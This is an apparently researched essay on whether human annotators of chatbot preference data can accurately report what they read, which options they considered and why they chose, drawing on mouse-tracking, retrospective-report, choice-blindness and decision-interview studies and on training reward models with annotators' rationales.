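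The researchers took 1,000 pairs from a public dataset that Anthropic had collected to train helpful chatbots. They recruited 300 people online, each of whom judged ten pairs, so every pair had three annotators. After each choice, annotators picked a reason, such as "more accurate" or "more concise", from a short list.

In 54% of judgements, annotators went back to a section they had already read. They re-read their chosen reply 38% of the time, the prompt 26% and the rejected reply 25%. Of those who re-read anything, 74% returned to their chosen reply last. De Langis and colleagues interpret this as a final check before submitting, but the recording can't show whether the annotator had already decided.

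Annotators also skipped an average of 21.7 words in the replies they rejected and 15.6 in those they chose, mostly towards the end. They apparently stopped reading a reply closely once they had seen enough to reject it. A label from an annotator who did this is weak evidence about the end of the rejected reply, but a reward model trained on that label treats the whole reply as rejected.

Annotators who agreed with each other re-read more often, while those who disagreed went back and forth more between the two replies. Those who disagreed also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315, and switched sections slightly more often. Annotators may return to a reply once to confirm a decision, but repeated switching suggests doubt. However, the differences are small, and difficult pairs could cause both the switching and the disagreement. How much of the text annotators read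 made no significant difference to agreement.

Mouse tracking could also change annotators' judgements. Revealing blurred text with a mouse is slower than ordinary reading. Some participants in a pilot study complained about this, while others said the method helped them focus. De Langis and colleagues didn't have a comparison group reading unblurred text. Their annotators matched the dataset's original labels 59% of the time, close to the 63% agreement the dataset's creators reported for their own annotators. This suggests that the blurring didn't change judgements drastically, but the comparison is too rough to rule out smaller effects.

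A reading record is most useful for showing what an annotator missed. If the annotator's mouse never reached the clause at the end of reply B about the credit expiring, the developer has good reason not to treat the label as approval of the short deadline. Asking the annotator whether they read the clause would be less reliable, because few people like to admit they didn't. The record is weaker evidence that an annotator did take in a clause, because someone can pass the mouse over text without absorbing it.

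Mouse tracking can't show whether an annotator considered an option that was never on the screen. An annotator who thinks of a full refund and rejects it may leave the same record as one who never thinks of it. The time an annotator spends on a sentence also doesn't show whether they liked it. In one PreferRead example, an annotator lingered on the odd claim that mayonnaise is "used as a weapon", then chose the reply that contained it.

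A developer could still use the recording to decide when to ask for an explanation, for instance only when an annotator has switched back and forth between two replies. The annotator would not have to talk or justify anything while choosing, but would have to explain the choice afterwards from memory.

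## Asking about a judgement after it has been made

In a retrospective report, an annotator chooses in silence and describes their thinking afterwards, from memory. Russo and colleagues note that people can leave out thoughts they had or report thoughts they never had. They argue that invention is usually the worse error, because researchers analyse invented thoughts as if they were real. Invention is usually worse in training data too. If an annotator forgets that they considered a full refund, the developer has one fewer rejected option, but if they invent having considered an exchange, the data includes a rejection that never happened. A false rejection like this put the exchange below a flat refusal in the earlier example.

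Kuusela and Paul (2000), in *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis*, found that people who thought aloud while deciding said more in total, and more about the steps between seeing the options and choosing one, while people who reported afterwards said more about the final choice. This is a drawback of asking afterwards for a developer who wants to know which options annotators rejected, because people reject options during those earlier steps and the label already records the final choice.

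In studies of website testing, researchers watch people use a site and ask what they are thinking, either during the task or afterwards. These studies suggest that people explain more when they report afterwards, but it is less clear that their reports reveal more problems. In *Retrospective vs. concurrent think-aloud protocols*, an experiment with a library catalogue, Van den Haak, De Jong and Schellens found that people mentioned more problems when they reported afterwards, but two later studies by the same researchers didn't confirm this.

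### How long to wait

Asking immediately doesn't guarantee an accurate answer. In a study by Russo and colleagues, students began their retrospective reports as soon as they had solved each problem, yet the researchers found substantial forgetting or fabrication in all four tasks. They compared these reports with what students said when thinking aloud. This comparison is imperfect because thinking aloud changed accuracy on two of the tasks. Some thoughts that seemed to have been forgotten may have occurred only to the students who thought aloud.

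Longer delays should make matters worse, probably more so for less memorable decisions. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed fire officers about difficult incidents for *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), and 13 of the incidents had happened more than a year earlier. The researchers thought the officers remembered even incidents from five to ten years back quite well, but they judged this by how detailed and vivid the accounts were, and a vivid account can be wrong. They also cite previous research showing that people report unusual events at work more accurately and completely than routine ones. Most annotation is routine, so an annotator who has judged forty refund replies since Monday is unlikely to remember on Friday what they thought about the ninth.

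### After each judgement or after a batch

A developer could ask after every judgement or save the questions for the end of a session. *Retrospective protocols in usability testing* (Willis and McDonald, 2016) compared the two approaches. Its 24 participants looked up information on two museum websites, with six tasks on each. They reported their thoughts after each task on one site and after all six on the other. In both cases, they watched a video of what they had done on screen.

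People gave more explanations for their actions when they reported after each task (median 12.5) than when they reported after a batch of tasks (median 8.5). They also said more about what they had expected to happen. When reporting after a batch, 15 of the 24 people noticed themselves generalising across tasks, and one person could no longer tell where one task ended and the next began.

But reporting after each task changed how people did the tasks. They took 144 seconds per task on average, compared with 121 when they reported at the end, and made more than twice as many wrong turns, but found about the same number of answers. Six people said they explored more when a report was due after each task, and one looked for things to do that would "give me something to say". An annotator who has to report after each judgement might similarly look for alternatives to have some to report.

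This weakens the main advantage of retrospective reports, which is that they don't affect the judgement, because after the first few questions annotators will expect the next one. Russo and colleagues' students also knew when a report was coming, and on some tasks those who had to report afterwards differed significantly in accuracy from those who did the same task without reporting. A reasonable compromise is to ask immediately, but only about a small random share of judgements, perhaps one in twenty. The annotator then has little reason to prepare an explanation for any particular reply. The developer can check whether occasional questions still affect the labels by never asking some annotators and comparing their labels with the rest.

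### Replays and other reminders

The best evidence for retrospective reports comes from studies that give people a reminder. Guan, Lee and colleagues (2006), in *The Validity of the Stimulated Retrospective Think-Aloud Method*, showed people a replay of what they had done and compared their reports with a record of their eye movements. The reports were valid accounts of what people had attended to, with a low risk of fabrication, and were no less accurate for harder tasks. Willis and McDonald put the share of inaccurate reports in that study at 3%. Until they had finished, participants didn't know they would have to report, so the request couldn't have changed what they did.

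Guan and colleagues checked something different from Russo and colleagues, who also gave some students a replay of their eye movements, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Eye movements can confirm that someone looked at a menu when they say they did, but not why they looked or what else they were thinking. Russo and colleagues also asked the students who saw the replay to explain why they had looked where they did, and acknowledge that this wording invites people to theorise about themselves. For annotation, Guan and colleagues' result is encouraging about reports of what someone read, but offers little reassurance about reports of alternatives that were never on the screen, such as a full refund the annotator thought of.

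Willis and McDonald also found that only about 3% of the remarks in their study involved forgetting or speculation, and concluded that the method is generally valid. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they counted a remark as forgetting when the speaker admitted to being unsure, so their count would miss anyone who confidently reported a thought they never had.

Reminders can also prompt thoughts that people didn't have during the task. All 24 participants said the video helped them remember, but 14 noticed things in it that they had missed the first time. One saw the answer to the third task while watching the video of the fourth. Similarly, an annotator in the refund case who rereads reply B to answer a question about it may notice for the first time that the credit expires within a week, then sincerely say they took the deadline into account. A developer could ask for the report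 before showing the replies again, and record separately anything the annotator adds after rereading them.

More elaborate replays may not be worth the extra effort. In *Eye tracking in retrospective think-aloud usability testing*, Elbabour, Alhadreti and Mayhew compared an ordinary video with one that also showed where people had looked, and found both effective. Willis and McDonald review earlier studies in which adding eye movements made no difference to how many problems people detected. This count measures how useful the reports are for improving a website, not how accurate they are.

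### An interview about difficult decisions

ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025) describes how the psychologist Gary Klein's first interview with a fire chief began. Klein wanted to know how experts choose under pressure, and the chief told him, "I don't make decisions." Klein and his colleagues heard much the same from other officers. In response, they developed an interview that became known as the critical decision method.

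*Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) sets out steps for interviewing an expert about a past decision. The interviewer and the expert first pick a real incident, preferably a recent one that someone with less experience might have handled badly. The expert tells the whole story with as few interruptions as possible. The interviewer then draws up a timeline and goes through it with the expert, asking what they noticed at each stage and when their understanding of the situation changed. Finally, the interviewer turns to the decision points, the moments when the expert could have acted differently.

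At each decision point, the interviewer has a set of questions, called probes, about what the expert was trying to achieve, what information they had and how much they trusted it. One probe is "What other options were considered?" Others ask how the expert selected the option, how conscious they were of making a decision, how long it took, and what a less experienced person might have done. In the fire study, an interview took about two hours, and coding each incident took another three to seven hours.

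Klein and colleagues used an early version of this interview with 26 officers, who had 23 years' experience on average, and identified 156 decision points in 32 incidents. Three of those incidents were stages of one oil pumping station fire that lasted almost a week and was unlike anything the local firefighters had dealt with.

| How officers settled on an action | Pumping station | All other incidents |
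|---|---|---|
| Recognised the situation and did what it usually calls for | 10 | 117 |
| Compared two or more options | 8 | 10 |
| Worked out a new option for an unfamiliar situation | 4 | 7 |
| Total decision points | 22 | 134 |

Officers therefore acted on recognition at 81% of decision points and compared options at under 12%. (Elsewhere the report gives 16 comparisons instead of 18, which would make the second figure 10%.) Klein and colleagues had expected to hear about decisions the officers found hard, and their interviewers looked first for signs of deliberation. This makes the result more convincing, because if the questions influenced the officers at all, they would have led them to report more comparisons.

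The percentages are still uncertain. The researchers describe this part of their analysis as largely inferential, and they didn't formally check whether two coders would classify a decision the same way. Officers may also have forgotten options they dismissed in a second or two. The share also depends on what counts as a decision point. The researchers counted any moment when at least two courses of action existed. Officers usually couldn't name any other option, so interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have done, and sometimes suggested an option themselves. By the researchers' count, only 28 of the 156 points involved more than one option that the officer had identified, and officers compared options at more than half of those 28.

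Some officers considered several options without comparing them with each other. One had to rescue a semi-conscious woman dangling from the supports of a road sign on a highway overpass. He thought of the standard harness and rejected it because it fastens from the front and she was face down. A rescue strap had the same problem, and he couldn't find a simple enough way to use it differently. Then he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, and ordered its use. This took less than a minute. He judged each option on whether it would work and took the first that seemed to. Afterwards he realised that a plain rope would have been better, but he hadn't thought of it at the time.

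An annotator writing a reply might work in the same way. They think of a full refund, see that policy forbids it, then think of partial credit and write that. Their report of the refund would be accurate, but it would show only that the refund failed a test, not which reply they liked better. It also wouldn't give any information about an exchange, which, like the rope, comes later in the queue or isn't in it at all.

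How far the fire study applies to annotators depends on the task. Someone who has to mark the better of two replies can hardly avoid comparing them. Someone who writes or corrects replies is closer to the fire officer, though with more time to deliberate. At the pumping station, officers compared options at 8 of 22 decision points, against 10 of 134 elsewhere. The firefighters there lacked relevant experience, had hours to decide and usually decided in groups, and any of these could explain the difference. Still, a developer would probably learn more by asking new annotators, or asking about unusual requests, than by asking an experienced annotator about a familiar one, such as a late refund.

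### Leaving room for "none"

Asking annotators "Which alternatives did you consider?" assumes that they considered some. An annotator who went straight to partial credit can say so, but it's easier to name a plausible alternative, such as a full refund. Klein's probe about other options makes the same assumption. This matters less in an interview than on an annotation form, because the interviewer has just heard the whole story and also asks whether the officer was aware of deciding anything.

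MNSI's *Local Rationality Questions Table* adapts Klein's probes for investigators of maternity care in England. One of its questions begins, "Were there any other options available at the time". This allows the answer "no", but it is about what was available rather than what the person thought of. An annotator could truthfully answer that a full refund was available even if they had never thought of it.

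Suppose an annotator wrote the partial-credit reply without thinking of any other reply. The answers below are guesses at how they might respond to different wordings of the question.

| Question | Possible answer | How the developer should treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Which alternatives did you consider? | "A full refund." | With suspicion, as the question asked for one |
| Did you consider a full refund? | "Yes, I suppose so." | As weak evidence, since the question supplied the option |
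| Was this the first reply you thought of, or did you think of another one first? | "It was the first." | As a report that there were no earlier options |
| What, if anything, went through your mind before you started writing? | "It's past the deadline, so credit." | As a report of a reason, with no rejected option |
| What else could someone have written? | "A full refund, or an exchange." | As a list of possible replies, none of them rejected |

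The third wording looks best for collecting rejected options, because it makes both answers sound normal. If the annotator thought of another reply, the developer can then ask what it was and why they didn't use it. The last wording is also useful, as long as the developer keeps its answers separate. It lets annotators list options they can think of now, so they have less reason to present them as options they considered at the time.

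If "none" is allowed, annotators who earn a fixed amount per task have a reason to give that answer whether or not it's true, because it is the quickest. The developer could make answering "none" as much work as naming alternatives by asking those who choose it what made the reply seem obvious.

Developers could test the wording by randomly assigning annotators different versions of the question. Suppose 80% name an alternative when asked which ones they considered, but only 40% do when asked whether their reply was the first they thought of. Either the first question led many people to invent options or the second led many to leave them out. Writing software that keeps deleted text could help settle which, because it would show which annotators typed something like "we can refund you in full" and then removed it. The better question would get more of these annotators to report an alternative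 without prompting those who wrote one reply straight through to name one too. But this check misses options that people rejected before typing anything.

### Random prompts and trained reporters

Some psychologists think people need training before they can describe their own thoughts, so even a careful question isn't enough. Russell Hurlburt began developing a method based on this view, descriptive experience sampling, in the early 1970s. Participants carry a beeper that goes off at random, typically six times a day. At each beep, they note what was in their mind just before it. Within 24 hours, an interviewer spends up to an hour going through the notes with them, asking questions such as "What, if anything, was in your experience at the moment of the beep?" The interviewer steers them away from generalisations like "I'm always talking to myself" and treats hesitation as a sign of doubt.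 The process usually lasts about six days, and the first day counts only as practice.

Hurlburt argues that people's general beliefs about their own minds are often wrong. One participant, Donald, thought his experience was mostly anxiety, but in many of his samples he was angry at his children. He denied this until he saw the samples. In one study, two researchers who interviewed the same participants separately classified their experiences in much the same way. The interviews therefore give consistent results, but both interviewers could be recording the same mistake. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who wrote a book with Hurlburt about the method, still considers such reports too open to distortion.

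Using this method for annotation would take a lot of time. Six days of sampling produce 36 reports, of which 30 are usable. An hour-long interview each day adds up to 12 hours of the annotator's and interviewer's combined time, or 24 minutes per usable report. A thousand usable reports would take 400 hours, not including the time spent annotating.

Most of those reports wouldn't mention a rejected option either. If an annotator takes three minutes to write a reply and thinks about a full refund for two seconds of it, a beep at a random moment has about a 1% chance of catching the thought. A prompt right after the reply is a better choice, even though it relies on memory. Developers could still use the easier parts of the method: unpredictable prompts, questions that include "if anything", and a practice session whose answers they discard.

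## Whether the reasons people give are the reasons they chose

An annotator can remember every option they considered and still be wrong about why they picked one. In the refund case, they may have chosen the response offering partial credit because it was longer, and thought of its concrete offer as a reason only when asked for one.

### What would count as a test

Introspective accuracy is how closely a person's account of a decision matches the process that produced the decision. Confabulation is a sincere but false account of one's own reasons, so an annotator who clicks at random and makes up a reason to get paid is lying, not confabulating.

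Checking whether people's stated reasons are accurate requires evidence other than their own explanations. Researchers can change one feature of a reply and see whether choices change. Suppose half of the annotators compare the refusal with reply B, and the other half with a version of B that apologises but offers no credit. If both halves prefer B equally often, the credit made no difference on average, even if everyone who saw it gives it as their reason. This measures the effect on the group, not on each annotator, because each annotator sees only one version. To test individuals, researchers can collect many choices from each person and fit a model that estimates how much each feature affected them. They can also trick people into explaining a choice they didn't make.

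A test of accuracy also needs to compare people's reports with an outsider's guesses. Someone who says they rented a flat for its location is probably right, but a stranger could have guessed that. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argue that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who knows the situation in outline. The comparison also has practical value for developers, because there would be little point in paying annotators to write down reasons that a stranger or a language model could guess equally well.

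The questions also have to be fair, and *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) sets out four requirements. Answers shouldn't depend on what people think the researcher wants to hear or on what makes them look good. The question should be about whatever led to the choice. Researchers should ask during the decision or soon after, and give people the same cues they had when choosing.

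### The stockings experiment and its critics

Nisbett and Wilson, posing as consumer researchers, asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. The researchers discovered this effect by accident, after failing to influence people's choices of clothing with smells.

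Nobody mentioned position when the interviewer asked why they had chosen a pair of stockings, and virtually everyone said no when asked directly whether position could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by asking themselves what would plausibly cause such a choice, rather than by looking inward, and quality is a more plausible reason for liking a stocking than its place on a table.

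In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Pairs like this doubled the average rate at which students gave the expected answer, in this case "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Students almost never gave the word pairs as the reason, and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide". On these figures, about half of the students who gave an expected answer would have given it anyway, and reasons like the mother's detergent may have been true for them. The experiment shows that some explanations were wrong or incomplete, but not which ones.

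Nisbett and Wilson relied heavily on a study by Nisbett and Bellows for their claim about observers. Participants read a long file about a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts, including whether she was attractive, had excellent academic results, or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants then judged her on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each judgement. Observers who hadn't read the file guessed what the effects would be.

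| Judgement of the applicant | Correlation between participants' reports and the actual effects | Correlation between participants' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| How sympathetic | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| How flexible | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How intelligent | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Participants were right about intelligence, but so were the observers, whose guesses correlated at 0.98 with the actual effects. Nisbett and Wilson argue that this is because everyone learns what is supposed to count as a sign of intelligence.

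The low correlations are much weaker evidence than they look. Each is calculated from only five pairs of numbers, one pair for each fact in the file. With five pairs, a measured correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91. The numbers are also averages over participants, so they can't show whether any one person was right about themselves. Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on perception of cognitive processes*, objected that Nisbett and Wilson had used the wrong statistical tests and had stated their theory so that no evidence could disprove it. Smith and Miller also reanalysed the job-applicant study and found clear signs that participants had access to their own reasons.

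Newell and Shanks argue that position was the wrong thing to ask shoppers about. People usually inspect items one at a time, from left to right. If the stockings are identical, a shopper who switches to the next pair whenever it is at least as good as the last will always choose the pair on the far right, even while thinking only about quality. Position is then no more the shopper's reason than the day of the week is for someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one.

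This defends only part of what the shoppers said. Quality may have been the standard they applied, but the pair they chose was no better than the others. Annotators could make the same mistake if they sincerely judge replies on accuracy but tend to favour the one they read last. They would report their standard correctly but misdescribe the two replies.

A commentary published with Newell and Shanks's review objects that the stockings gave people no good reason to prefer any pair, so any reason they offered was bound to be wrong. It compares drawing conclusions about ordinary choices from this to judging people's colour vision by testing it in dim light. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics ask people about the psychological causes of a decision, when introspection should be expected to reveal the process of deciding.

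Newell and Shanks also cite later studies in which people predicted their own responses better than observers did. The wider dispute over unconscious influences continues. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree that poor questions have weakened the evidence for such influences, but reply that Newell and Shanks understate how much evidence there is.

Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong about their reasons, and didn't claim that people always are. They admit they were no better than their participants at predicting what would have an effect. They expect accurate reports when the true cause is easy to notice and seems plausible, and no other plausible cause competes with it. They expect people to miss the effects of position, order, contrast with whatever came before, and things that didn't happen. An annotator might therefore report correctly that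 a reply broke the shop's policy, but would be less likely to realise that they liked a reply because the previous one was terrible, or disliked it because it never apologised.

### Explaining a choice one didn't make

In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues describe Nisbett and Wilson's article as perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but note that no experimental programme was continuing its work. They had begun one a year earlier, using a card trick that could detect when individuals gave false reasons.

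*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in which 120 people saw 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. Three times, the experimenter secretly handed them the rejected photograph instead.

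Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Counting everyone who later said they had suspected something raises this to at most 26%. People were no better at noticing when the two faces looked very different. Among those who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted such a swap. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness.

People explained the swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some mentioned features that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others described the face they had picked, for instance by praising a smile while looking at a solemn face.

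Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people also invent most of their reasons for real choices, since their explanations for real and swapped choices are so alike. But invented reasons can resemble real ones without the real ones being invented too. The swap also pushes people towards confabulation, because they have to explain a preference they never had, using a photograph they have no reason to distrust, whereas after a real choice they may remember a real reason. The experiment does show that researchers can't easily recognise a false reason by how it sounds, so a developer shouldn't trust a rationale just because it is confident and detailed.

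### Swapped replies in AI feedback

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick with chatbot replies. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs from Anthropic's public preference dataset and explained ten of their choices. For four of those ten, the page that asked for an explanation showed only the reply they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

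Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Wu then used language models to classify each explanation by which reply it described, and checked the classifications by hand.

| What the explanation did | Number out of 200 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 18 | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Described the reply the person had chosen | 69 | Praised details about Columbus that only the chosen reply contained |
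| Described the swapped reply | 42 | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Was too vague to match to either | 71 | "Good response. I like it" |

The 42 explanations that described the swapped reply are clear cases of confabulation. One participant had chosen a reply about why people call Lucifer the morning star. When shown the rejected reply instead, which wrongly stated that Lucifer is a planet, they praised it for being "specific and accurate".

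But when people missed the swap and gave an explanation specific enough to classify, 62% of the explanations matched the reply they had originally chosen. Wu attributes this to implicit memory, meaning that people remembered their choice without realising the page contradicted it. Some may also have missed the swap because they already had a reason in mind and wrote it down without rereading the reply. If so, the 91% figure is a poor measure of how often annotators confabulate.

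Some participants also noticed more than they reported at the time. By Wu's count, 40% showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine people who described them in a final questionnaire but had never objected to one. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) presents evidence from pupil size and behaviour that people can detect a swap without reporting it. Wu argues that this doesn't matter for training, because annotation platforms record only what annotators report. That is a fair point about wrong labels that nobody corrects, but unreported detection does matter to whether people know their own reasons, because someone who notices a swap and goes along with it out of politeness isn't confabulating.

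Many of the preferences may have been weak. Participants agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A person who thinks two replies are about equally good has less reason to object when shown the one they didn't choose as if they had chosen it, although the similarity of the options made no difference in the experiment with faces.

Wu classified explanations only for the swapped choices, so the study doesn't measure how often people gave false or vague reasons for choices they had really made. Ordinary annotation doesn't swap choices, and professional platforms often keep both replies on screen. A developer who asks for reasons should also keep both replies visible and mark the one the annotator picked. That would prevent the mix-up Wu created, but annotators could still write explanations like "Good response. I like it", which are almost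 useless to a developer even when true.

### Evidence that people know what they weighed

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest evidence that people do know their own reasons. Its five studies had 1,144 participants, of whom 723 made 100 choices each, either between imaginary homes to rent or between real films. A table listed nine attributes of each option, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute.

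The researchers fitted a model to each person's choices to estimate how heavily the person had weighted each attribute, much as a developer fits a reward model to preference labels. They then compared the nine estimated weights with the nine the person reported. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in the other and 0.57 for films. The researchers also described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher, and senior academics had the lowest average prediction, 0.32.

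About half of the participants who chose between homes relied on a single attribute, which made their task easy because they only had to name it. The correlations fell only slightly when such people were excluded, to 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films.

People were worse at reporting how they had turned their weights into a choice. They might have considered every attribute in proportion to its importance, or taken one or more of three shortcuts: using a single attribute, treating every attribute they cared about as equally important, and noting which option was better on each attribute but not by how much. Between 35% and 47% of participants correctly reported their full method, compared with 17% expected by chance. The decision scientists' prediction of 36% was about right on this point.

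These shortcuts may explain why older studies made people look less accurate. According to Morris and colleagues, researchers in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes in proportion, but only 40% of participants in the Morris study did. If a model is based on the wrong decision method, its estimates of a person's weights can be wrong, and that person's accurate report then looks like a mistake.

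Morris and colleagues also recruited 421 observers, showed each of them all the choices one person had made, and paid them according to how accurately they worked out that person's weights and method. This is a tougher comparison than Nisbett and Wilson's, whose observers saw only a description of the situation. The people who had made the choices received no such bonus but were still more accurate. Their reported weights correlated more strongly with the estimated weights than the observers' did, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. They were also 24% to 35% more likely to name the correct method.

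So people could report something about their choices that a motivated stranger couldn't work out by studying them. Morris and colleagues think the most likely explanation is direct introspection, but acknowledge that people may instead have relied on what they already knew about themselves, such as that they would hate a small home. Which explanation is right matters for theories of the mind, but much less for a developer, who only needs the report to be accurate.

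The conditions did favour accurate reports. The table listed every attribute that could have mattered, so participants didn't have to find their own words for what they liked. The instructions told them from the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it. Paying attention in this way could have changed their choices, as could thinking aloud.

Morris and colleagues also asked about a pattern across 100 choices, whereas a rationale usually explains a single choice. Someone can know that they generally give location the most weight and still be wrong about why they picked a particular home. Participants described their decisions in their own words before they rated the attributes, but the researchers didn't analyse those descriptions. Their results are therefore better evidence for asking annotators to rate a list of features than for asking them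 to write their reasons.

### Features people say they ignored

Survey researchers sometimes ask people which attributes they ignored, rather than which ones mattered, and call the answers stated attribute non-attendance. People often say they ignored an attribute when they actually gave it some weight, as in the Lebanese survey about food certificates.

An annotator can give a factor a small weight and believe they ignored it. Suppose that, for one annotator, a factual error lowers a reply's reward by 3 and each extra word lowers it by 0.01. The annotator may sincerely say they ignored length, because 50 extra words would never outweigh an error. But when two replies are equally accurate and one is 100 words longer, their rewards differ by 1, and the annotator picks the shorter reply 73% of the time. A developer who believed the annotator would remove length from the model and fail to predict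 these choices.

A scale lets people report small weights instead of rounding them down to zero. Morris and colleagues used one that ran from not caring about an attribute at all to the attribute completely determining the choice. They also checked whether people had seemed accurate only because they knew which attributes they had ignored. After dropping every attribute that a person had rated at or near zero, they still found average correlations of 0.75 and 0.80 for homes and 0.51 for films.

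### Judgements without a settled preference

Asking why an annotator preferred a reply assumes that they did prefer it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many annotations express no settled preference. Some are what survey researchers call non-attitudes, answers people give without having an opinion, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. In a well-known 1964 study, people asked the same political questions months apart often gave answers that had little to do with their earlier ones.

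Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar inconsistency in two datasets where the same annotator had rated very similar material more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, the dataset of conversations about values, 20% of these pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, where annotators rate how harmful a prompt is, 36% of pairs did. One PRISM annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

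The researchers then examined 44 cases in PRISM where an annotator had rated identical text inconsistently, and classified 25 of them (57%) as non-attitudes. This doesn't mean that 57% of all annotations are non-attitudes, because the researchers selected these cases for inconsistency. The classification also relied on judging whether the text gave anyone a reason to have a preference, and the researchers put every inconsistent rating of generic text, such as a greeting, in this category. But those ratings could have other explanations, since an annotator might score the same greeting differently if the other replies they had in mind were better or worse.

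An annotator with no preference has no true reason to report, like the shoppers with the stockings. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute another 14 of the 44 cases to preferences that annotators constructed on the spot, and the reasons given for these may be true. One annotator rated a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. They may have seen it as balanced when they gave it 87 and evasive when they gave it 54. Each reason could accurately explain its score, but a developer couldn't use either to predict how the annotator will judge the next neutral answer.

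Ghafouri and colleagues accept that annotators probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better. When the replies are closer in quality, a developer could let annotators say they have no preference and ask only the others for reasons. Survey answers shift dramatically when "I don't know" is an option, so this might remove many labels, but they would be the ones that reflect the weakest preferences.

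### Which of these tasks annotation resembles

The evidence conflicts less than it seems to, because the tasks were so different. The shoppers had no good reason to prefer one pair of stockings, and the people who didn't notice a swap were explaining a preference they didn't have. Participants in the study by Morris and colleagues chose between options whose differences were listed in a table, and many used simple rules that are easy to describe.

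Judging two chatbot replies is most like judging two faces, because the options differ in many ways at once, nobody lists the differences, and people often form an overall impression before they try to explain it. The swapping experiments show that people can give false reasons for such judgements, but not how often they do so when nobody has swapped anything. There seems to be no direct measurement of this for chatbot replies.

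Some annotation is more like using a table of features to choose a home. If the guidelines list accuracy, policy and tone, and one reply plainly breaks the policy, an annotator who cites the policy is probably giving the real reason. Nisbett and Wilson found that even in the older research, stockbrokers and clinical psychologists could report to some extent what they had weighed. They attributed this to training, since both professions learn explicit rules about what should count. Annotators who have studied guidelines might likewise recite the rules instead of reporting how they chose. To check for this, Nisbett and Wilson suggest asking people before they start how much weight they will give each factor, or asking how much a typical colleague would give. If those answers predict an annotator's choices as well as the annotator's later report does, the report adds no information about how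 the annotator chose.

A developer could adapt Morris and colleagues' design to measure how accurately annotators report their reasons for choosing between chatbot replies. A language model would write pairs of replies that vary independently in length, tone, accuracy and how concrete an offer they make. Each annotator would judge 100 pairs, explain a few of the choices in their own words, and then rate how much each feature mattered. The developer could compare these ratings with weights estimated from the annotator's choices, and pay other annotators to guess the weights.

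To check whether an annotator picked reply B for its concrete offer, as they said, the developer can remove the offer, change nothing else, and show them the pair again a few days later. If the reason was true, the annotator should now be less likely to pick B. One changed answer would prove little, because people often switch when they rejudge an unchanged pair. The developer would therefore also need to repeat some unaltered pairs, and see whether annotators switch more often when the stated reason has been removed.

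## What happens when reward models are trained on people's reasons

Developers can train on annotators' reasons without first checking how accurate those reasons are. In 2007, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko used film reviews in which an annotator had marked the passages that showed whether the critic liked the film. They trained a program to classify each review with less confidence when those passages were missing. It classified new reviews more accurately than a program trained only on whether each critic liked the film.

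Newer work mostly uses reasons that annotators write in their own words. It also mostly trains generative reward models, which write out reasons before giving a verdict, rather than ordinary reward models, which only return a score.

### Three ways to use a written reason

Suppose the annotator in the refund case prefers the partial credit, B, to the refusal, A, and writes, "B offers something concrete, but A just says no." A developer could train the reward model to produce this sentence, one word at a time, followed by the verdict "B".

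The developer could instead add a term to the loss, which is the quantity that training minimises. The reward model would still learn to score B above A, but would also have to predict the annotator's reason:

loss = preference loss + α × reason loss,

where α sets how much the reason counts. The hope is that a model that can predict "concrete offer" has learned to detect concrete offers, and that this will improve its scores.

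The annotator's reason can also be used to grade the reward model's own reasons. The reward model writes its reasons and a verdict, and another language model scores how well those reasons agree with the annotator's. Training then makes the highest-scoring judgements more likely. A reward model that wrote "A leaves the customer with nothing" would get credit for making the same point as the annotator, whereas imitation would push it towards the annotator's exact words.

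### Imitating reasons

An early test of imitation gave a negative result. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia released what they believe was the first open, general-purpose preference dataset with reasons written by people. For most pairs, three to five annotators rated each reply on scales such as correctness, said which was better and by how much, and justified their choice. Some justifications were vague. An example justification in the guidelines reads "the style and formatting of the better response is preferred".

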